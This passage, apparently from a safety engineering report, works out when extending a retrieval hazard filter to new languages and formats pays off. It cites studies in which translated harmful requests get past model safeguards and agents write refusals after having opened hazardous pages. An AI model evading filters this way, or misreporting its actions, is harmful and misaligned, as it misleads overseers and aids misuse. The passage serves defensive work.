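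When a filter removes a source, a short notice with the title and a link lets the researcher open the page themselves. Without a notice, the answer can look complete, and the researcher has no reason to search further. Developers have learned that users resent hidden interventions. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed a policy of hidden safeguards in June 2026.

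A notice also shows an ill-intentioned user which pages the filter flags as dangerous. At the 1.8% precision in the first example, the flagged pages would be of little use to someone looking for hazards, but at 50% they would be a good guide. An operator with a precise filter could include the link only when a page's score is borderline, and otherwise say only that it withheld a source.

Qualified reviewers are scarce, so most appeals should begin with an automatic recheck by a better guard. This is cheap enough to run on every flagged page without waiting for a complaint. In the first example, the filter flagged 5,090 of a million pages. Rechecking them with a guard that takes 13 seconds per page would use about 18 GPU-hours, or roughly USD 92 at the rental price assumed earlier. If that guard cleared 80% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 5% of the flagged hazardous pages, false alarms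 would fall from 5,000 to 1,000 and recall would fall from 90% to 85.5%.

The reader of a flagged page waits 13 seconds longer, and a person can review the remaining disputes. If 2% of the 1,000 readers appeal and each case takes half an hour, appeals take 10 hours of expert time per million pages. A successful appeal should correct the stored verdict for everyone. An appeal should succeed only after a fresh reading of the document, because a reviewer who relies on the appellant's account of a Thai paper can be talked into releasing a hazardous one.

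## Deciding which gaps to close first

Even an inexpensive filter with few false alarms adds some cost with each new language and format, and few operators can close all their gaps at once. To rank the gaps, an operator needs to measure page-processing costs, false alarms and the harm that the filter prevents in a common unit, which a simple inequality provides.

### A decision rule per page

Extending the filter to a gap is worthwhile when

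p × r × u × H > c + f × k

The left side is the harm prevented per average page in the gap, and the right side is the cost per page. The values below are invented for a worked case:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Prevalence of hazardous pages in the gap | 0.00001 |
| r | Gain in recall from the extension | 0.5 |
| u | Share of the hazard that no other safeguard stops and the user can't easily get elsewhere | 0.2 |
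| H | Expected harm from one such page reaching the model | unknown |
| c | Cost of processing a page | USD 0.0015 |
| f | False positive rate | 0.005 |
| k | Cost of one false alarm | USD 2 |

The processing cost matches the lower parsing price used earlier, and USD 2 is about two minutes of a researcher's time at USD 60 an hour.

The right side is USD 0.0115. On the left, p × r × u is one millionth, so the extension pays for itself if H exceeds USD 11,500. False alarms cost USD 0.01 per page, about seven times as much as processing.

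The figure is easier to interpret as a cost per hazardous page caught. The filter has to process 200,000 pages to catch one, which costs USD 300, and about 1,000 false alarms cost another USD 2,000. Only one catch in five prevents any harm, so each useful catch costs five times USD 2,300, which is USD 11,500 again. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses a similar formula based on prevalence, precision and recall. Its "intervention efficacy", the chance that acting on a correct warning prevents the event, has much the same role as u.

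Solving for H lets the operator postpone the hardest estimate. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for US government agencies, calls this break-even analysis. An agency that can't put a price on a benefit calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover the costs. In the primer's example, a water-quality rule costs USD 105 million a year, so the agency must judge whether cleaner rivers are worth at least that much.

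### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time by a factor of ten gives these break-even values of H:

| Input | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| p | USD 115,000 | USD 1,150 |
| r | USD 115,000 | USD 5,750 (r can't exceed 1) |
| u | USD 115,000 | USD 2,300 (u can't exceed 1) |
| f or k | USD 2,500 | USD 101,500 |
| c | USD 10,150 | USD 25,000 |

A tenfold error in the processing cost changes the result by little more than a factor of two. An operator with limited time should therefore work on estimating prevalence and false alarms rather than refining the computing budget. If every input except r is wrong in the same direction, the break-even H can be as low as USD 5 or as high as USD 100 million, and the rule can't be used to make a decision when the inputs are that uncertain.

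A tenfold range for f is realistic. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a keyword filter for training data with three levels of strictness. On a collection of coronavirus research papers, the levels removed 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% of the records. If all of those records were harmless, the break-even H in the worked case would be about USD 10,700, USD 419,000 and USD 1.4 million. A stricter level also catches more hazards, but raising r from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 would only halve these figures. Strictness may therefore matter more than the choice of language.

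### How large H might be

Published risk estimates give a rough idea of H, though they cover whole scenarios, not single pages. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that if AI gave many more people the skills to make a pathogen and plan an attack, and no further safeguards were added, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly USD 100 billion. The 90% range for total expected deaths in that scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

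Converting that figure to damage per page takes two guesses. If 1% of the damage depended on retrieved pages, and AI systems delivered a million such pages a year, H would be USD 1,000. If the share were 10% and the number of pages 100,000, H would be USD 100,000. The break-even value of USD 11,500 lies between these two estimates.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that increase is 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, a tenth of Righetti's figure, although a real epidemic could kill many more. With the same two guesses, H would be USD 100 or USD 10,000, both below break-even.

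The calculation can also be reversed to find the smallest increase in risk that would justify an extension. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes hold is 2.5 million deaths, or about USD 21 trillion at the same value per death. The extension in the worked case is worth its cost if one more hazardous page that nothing else would stop raises the probability of such an epidemic by at least 1 in 1.8 billion. Nobody can measure a probability that small, but two people who disagree about an extension can use the figure to check whether they disagree about the danger or the filter.

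### Ranking three gaps

The rule so far leaves out fixed costs such as training data, expert labelling and test sets. It also leaves out traffic, which determines how many pages share those costs:

net benefit per year = pages per year × (p × r × u × H − c − f × k) − fixed cost per year

Suppose gap A is a heavily used language that the filter already reads in part. Gap B is a file format it can't read at all, and gap C is a language that appears in few retrieved documents. All the figures are invented.

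| | Gap A | Gap B | Gap C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per year | 400 million | 20 million | 1 million |
| p | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| r | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| u | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| c | USD 0.0002 | USD 0.0015 | USD 0.0005 |
| f | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| k | USD 2 | USD 2 | USD 5 |
| Fixed cost per year | USD 400,000 | USD 300,000 | USD 150,000 |
| **Break-even H** | USD 8,000 | USD 4,400 | USD 200,500 |
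| Net benefit if H is USD 5,000 | −USD 480,000 | USD 70,000 | −USD 195,500 |
| Net benefit if H is USD 50,000 | USD 6.7 million | USD 5.5 million | −USD 150,500 |
| Net benefit if H is USD 500,000 | USD 78.7 million | USD 59.5 million | USD 0.3 million |

Gap A has the largest net benefit once H exceeds about USD 18,750, because of its traffic. Gap B has the lowest break-even value of H, so it is the safer first choice for an operator who has little idea what H is. Gap C comes last unless H is so small that closing gap A would lose more money.

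Three quarters of gap C's cost per page is fixed. If a guard built for another language also worked for gap C without new training data, and the operator could reuse existing tests, the break-even H would fall to about USD 50,500. Operators should therefore look for groups of gaps that one project can close.

### How language affects the inputs

The language of a request and the language of a page affect different parts of the rule. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested the two separately in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that directly helped with the request, and recorded whether the model opened the page and whether its answer was harmful. They then repeated the test with either the request or the page translated.

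Translating harmful requests from English into six other languages raised the share for which the models opened the page from 46.9% to an average of 67.4%, with an increase in every model. In four commercial models, switching from English to one of these languages raised the rate for harmful requests from 39.1% to 73.3%, while the rate for harmless requests stayed at about 95%. When the researchers supplied no address, the commercial models tried to open a page for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and for 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages.

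Translating only the page did not consistently increase harm. The average change was −0.9 percentage points in four small open models and −3.1 in the four commercial ones. A translated hazardous page was about as harmful as the English original, so these results give no reason to set a different H for each language.

For users who write in other languages, the extra page openings raise p by a factor of 1.4 in the main test and 1.6 to 3.9 in the test without an address. These increases are small compared with a tenfold uncertainty, and the additional hazardous pages may be in English, which the filter already handles. The increases are therefore only weak evidence for adding document languages.

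The language of the request also affects u. Once the commercial models had opened a page, 46.5% of their answers were harmful in English, 67.2% in two languages with a lot of web text, and 60.7% in four with little. In the worked case, a u of 0.2 could mean that the model answers harmfully half the time, an output filter misses half of those answers, and 80% of the information is hard to get elsewhere. If the model instead answers harmfully 67% of the time, u rises to 0.27 and the break-even H falls to about USD 8,600. These commercial models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

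u may not always be higher outside English. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 61 model configurations on harmful prompts in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. In the one model family where failure to understand the other languages seemed a possible explanation, they found that it accounted for only 2.2% of responses, and English remained the least safe by 6 to 9 percentage points.

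The count of 22 overstates how common this reversal is. A configuration is a model with one of four sampling settings, so the 22 come from only six or seven models in three families. A second set of prompts showed the same reversal in 22 of 53 configurations, but partly in different families. The tests didn't involve retrieval, so they mainly show that the pattern depends on the model and that the operator has to measure it on its own model.

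Where no measurement exists yet, the English value is a reasonable starting point. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), government AI institutes tested two open models in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in the other languages than in English, with results within about 10% to 15% of the English ones.

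An estimate's figure for the gain in recall may be less reliable than any of its figures about language. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of one set of violations but 54% of attacks that hide instructions in an agent's material, with false positive rates of 9% and 10% respectively. At a 9% false positive rate, the break-even H in the worked case rises from USD 11,500 to USD 181,500. Recall on one kind of harm is a poor guide to recall on another, so r has to come from a test on hazardous documents.

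### Harmful answers after harmless pages

Screening retrieved documents can't prevent all the harm that follows a search. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models harmful requests along with pages that ranged from warnings against the act to direct help with it. A judge model scored each answer from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average score was 1.80 with no page, 2.25 with a page that argued against the act, and 2.91 with one that directly helped.

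Pages on unrelated subjects brought the average back to 1.72, so a page's topic seems to matter more than its presence. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the warning pages. The researchers suggest that a page on a dangerous subject prompts the model to use information from its training.

A hazard filter should let these warning pages through, since they are legitimate reading. But with a warning page, the rise over no page was already about 40% as large as with a directly helpful page. A filter that removed the helpful page would therefore eliminate only about 60% of the rise if the model found a warning instead. An operator whose model behaves this way should lower u accordingly.

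Many models probably behave better than that. Warning pages also raised the scores in six commercial models, but by only 0.07 to 0.09 points in three of them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) found that three of five open models gave harmful answers no more often than usual when given documents that covered a dangerous topic but didn't contain the answer. The rate rose slightly in a fourth model and clearly in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B.

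The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement. Four of the eight open models in the test of warning pages were also Qwen2.5 models. Their scores rose by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

Documents that contained the answer had a much larger effect in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The five models answered between 6% and 26% of the harmful questions correctly without any document, and between 41% and 91% with the right one. As in *Deep Ignorance*, the document supplied information that most of the models lacked.

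A model may also answer without opening any page. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested seven open models in *Before Retrieval Begins* and found that such answers added 11.2 percentage points to the average rate of harmful responses. Mistral-7B, an older model, accounted for 8.5 of those points. Withholding a page achieves little if the model will provide the same information without it, but most of the tested models rarely did so.

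### Three coverage policies

#### Cover everything the model can read

The best argument for complete coverage is that people looking for hazardous material respond to the filter by moving to gaps that are still open, while the ranking above treats p as fixed. Closing gaps A and B would stop an extra 1,280 hazardous pages a year. If 5% of those attempts moved to gap C, hazardous pages there would rise from 10 to 74 a year, and its break-even H would fall from USD 200,500 to about USD 27,000. A determined person needs only one gap, so closing the last one could be worth more than closing the first. Anthropic started with a broad biology classifier because misuse could be catastrophic, and that reason also favours wide coverage over a precise estimate of costs.

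Complete coverage is also easy to audit, because a reviewer doesn't need to know H to compare what the model reads with what the filter reads.

The audit can mislead, however, because a language counts as covered even if the filter misses most hazards in it. Catching the last hazards may also cause more false alarms. *ShadowBench-MCP* (2026) compares two defences against unwanted tool calls by AI agents. The narrower one stopped 8 of 14 and sent no harmless cases for review. The broader one stopped all 14 but also sent 7 harmless cases for review. The test had only 48 cases and didn't involve documents, but a hazard filter faces the same tradeoff.

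The argument from determined adversaries is also limited, because a person who converts a document into another language or format to get it past the filter already has the document. The filter can block only the model's help in understanding it, and a check on the model's answer may also block that help.

#### Close gaps by expected benefit

Money and qualified reviewers are limited, so using them to close one gap leaves another open. In the invented example, closing gap B has fixed costs of USD 300,000 a year and stops 480 hazardous pages, while closing gap C costs USD 150,000 and stops five. An operator who insists on closing every gap before release may delay the improvement from closing gap B for months.

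The ranking depends on guesses, but it is still useful if the operator calculates it with low, central and high inputs and starts with gaps that rank well in most cases. The estimate for each gap should also include a share of the attempts that move there from gaps already closed. The total can still hide a heavy burden on a few people, such as the Lassa researcher in the earlier example. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs asks agencies to report separately who bears the costs and who benefits, and an operator could do the same by language and field.

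#### Screen requests and answers instead

A request often shows a purpose that isn't clear from the page. In the work on warning pages, Nawal and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3 on the pages alone, and it flagged only 39.4% of those that directly helped with a harmful act. Given the request and the page together, it flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones.

Checking only requests and answers would avoid parsing and leave fewer texts to check, since a session may have one request but 40 papers. Checking answers can also catch harmful details that came from the model rather than from a page. The operator would still need a guard that works in its users' languages, but not in every language on the web.

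The good result for pairs depended heavily on the request, though. When the researchers replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, the guard flagged only 35.0% of the pairs. A filter that checked answers stopped most of the harmful ones in their tests, but had a false positive rate of 21% to 25%.

An agent's answers are also an incomplete record of what it does. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues found that when a model opened a page for a harmful request, it also gave a written refusal in 33.6% of cases. Those answers looked safe even though the model had used the tool. This mismatch may matter more when the tool can place orders, since opening a page is fairly harmless.

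On this evidence, checks on requests and answers should come first in every language that users write in, because they catch harm that document screening can't. Document screening is still needed, since a neutral request can retrieve a dangerous page. The best way to rank the remaining document gaps is by expected benefit, allowing for people who move from one gap to another. Complete coverage is a sensible goal for an operator who believes H is very high, provided each new language or format must also pass a recall test.

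### When the operator blocks unreadable content

The rule so far assumes that the operator lets unread pages through. If the operator blocks them, the extension lets a few hazardous pages past along with the harmless ones, so a very high H becomes a reason not to extend. With the numbers from the worked case, the three possible treatments cost:

| Treatment of pages in the gap | Cost per page | Cheapest when H is |
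|---|---|---|
| Let all of them through | 0.000002 × H | below USD 11,500 |
| Filter them | 0.000001 × H + USD 0.0115 | between USD 11,500 and USD 1.99 million |
| Block all of them | USD 2 | above USD 1.99 million |

Filtering is the best choice across a wide range of H, so an operator who now blocks everything can often justify extending the filter without knowing H precisely. The upper limit of that range is probably higher than the table shows, because a reader can look for a similar paper when one is blocked, but often not when every paper in a language is. If each blocked page costs USD 20 as a result, blocking becomes the cheapest treatment only when H is above about USD 20 million.

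Whether the operator lets pages through or blocks them by default can reverse a ranking. If the operator lets pages in gap C through, closing the gap loses USD 150,500 a year at an H of USD 50,000. If the operator blocks them, closing the gap has a net benefit of about USD 4.75 million, because readers regain 99% of the harmless pages. Gap C, which was last in the first ranking, then comes close to gap B.

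*PolicyGuard* (2026) argues for blocking by default. Its system checks prompts for confidential data before they leave a company's coding tools, and blocks them after any timeout, parsing failure or unclear verdict, because a leak is irreversible while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. That reasoning is less convincing for retrieved pages, which are usually public already and almost all harmless. Blocking is easier to defend during a brief timeout, when the system can try again, than for every page in an unsupported language.

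### Introducing an extension in stages

#### Log without blocking

The operator should first run the new filter on live traffic and record its verdicts without acting on them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes this "shadow mode", in which new controls on a company's AI traffic block nothing until administrators understand their effect. A rule that skips this trial can block requests immediately.

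An operator that blocks unread pages should keep blocking them during the trial while the filter scores them in the background. The log should hold scores and file fingerprints, because storing the full text of flagged pages would turn it into a collection of hazardous documents. Under tighter access controls, experts can retrieve the few pages they need to review.

Gap B would produce a million pages in about 18 days, but Gap C would take a year, so the operator may have to collect more pages for Gap C by running test queries.

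#### Measure the inputs

The log gives c directly, and a reviewed sample gives f. The log can't show what the filter missed, so r still needs the separate recall test.

Prevalence is harder to estimate. At the rates in the worked case, a million pages contain about ten hazardous ones, and the filter flags about five of those along with 5,000 harmless pages. A stronger guard can clear most of the harmless flags before experts read the rest. Even if the review were perfect, the estimate would be imprecise, because a count of five is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 12. The operator should therefore run the calculation with both a low and a high value of p.

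Automated judges can help with the labelling, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science concluded that people still need to check them, especially where the harm is subtle.

These measurements also determine whether a language can have its own threshold. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests separate thresholds for groups of cases under a fixed safety target. In a recommendation system, using two groups instead of one raised the share of cases the system could handle from 65% to 79%. Splitting the data into smaller groups eventually reversed the gain because each group had too few examples. A rarely used language may therefore do better at first with a threshold shared among languages with similar scores.

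#### Release to a growing share of users

After the trial, the filter can start acting for a small random share of users. Because these users are chosen at random, the operator can compare their answers and complaints with everyone else's. In gap B, 1% of traffic is about 3,850 pages a week, which should produce about 19 false alarms. If it produces 200, the operator can stop the rollout before it affects the other 99% of users.

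The same 1% would be almost useless in gap C, where it would cover only 190 pages and produce about two false alarms a week. Starting with a quarter of the traffic would produce about 48 false alarms a week. The share should be increased only after enough pages have been processed to detect a serious problem, not after a fixed number of days.

#### Set conditions for withdrawal

The operator should decide in advance which results would end the extension. The decision rule supplies a limit for the false positive rate:

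highest acceptable f = (p × r × u × H − c) ÷ k

With an assumed H of USD 50,000, the limit in the worked case is about 2.4%. If f stays at 0.5%, the gain in recall can fall from 50% to about 12% before the costs exceed the benefit. These limits apply to the average page, so the operator also needs limits for groups that bear a heavy burden, such as researchers whose papers fall near the boundary. Writing the limits down before release makes it harder to excuse a poor result later.

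Checking the filters takes continuing work. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a monitor that detects changes in a safety classifier's traffic. It raised an alarm in all 100 simulated cases in which a new kind of harm appeared, but also in 14 of 90 in which nothing had changed. The median simulated case needed 600 labels. At a similar false alarm rate, an operator monitoring 20 languages would get about three false alarms per round. An alarm should therefore start a review of new pages, not automatically switch off the filter.

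The withdrawal plan must also say what happens to the pages afterwards. If the operator used to block every page in the newly covered language or format, switching the filter off would bring back that block and cut readers off from documents they now rely on. It is better to return to the last working version and keep the new filter running in shadow mode until someone finds the fault.
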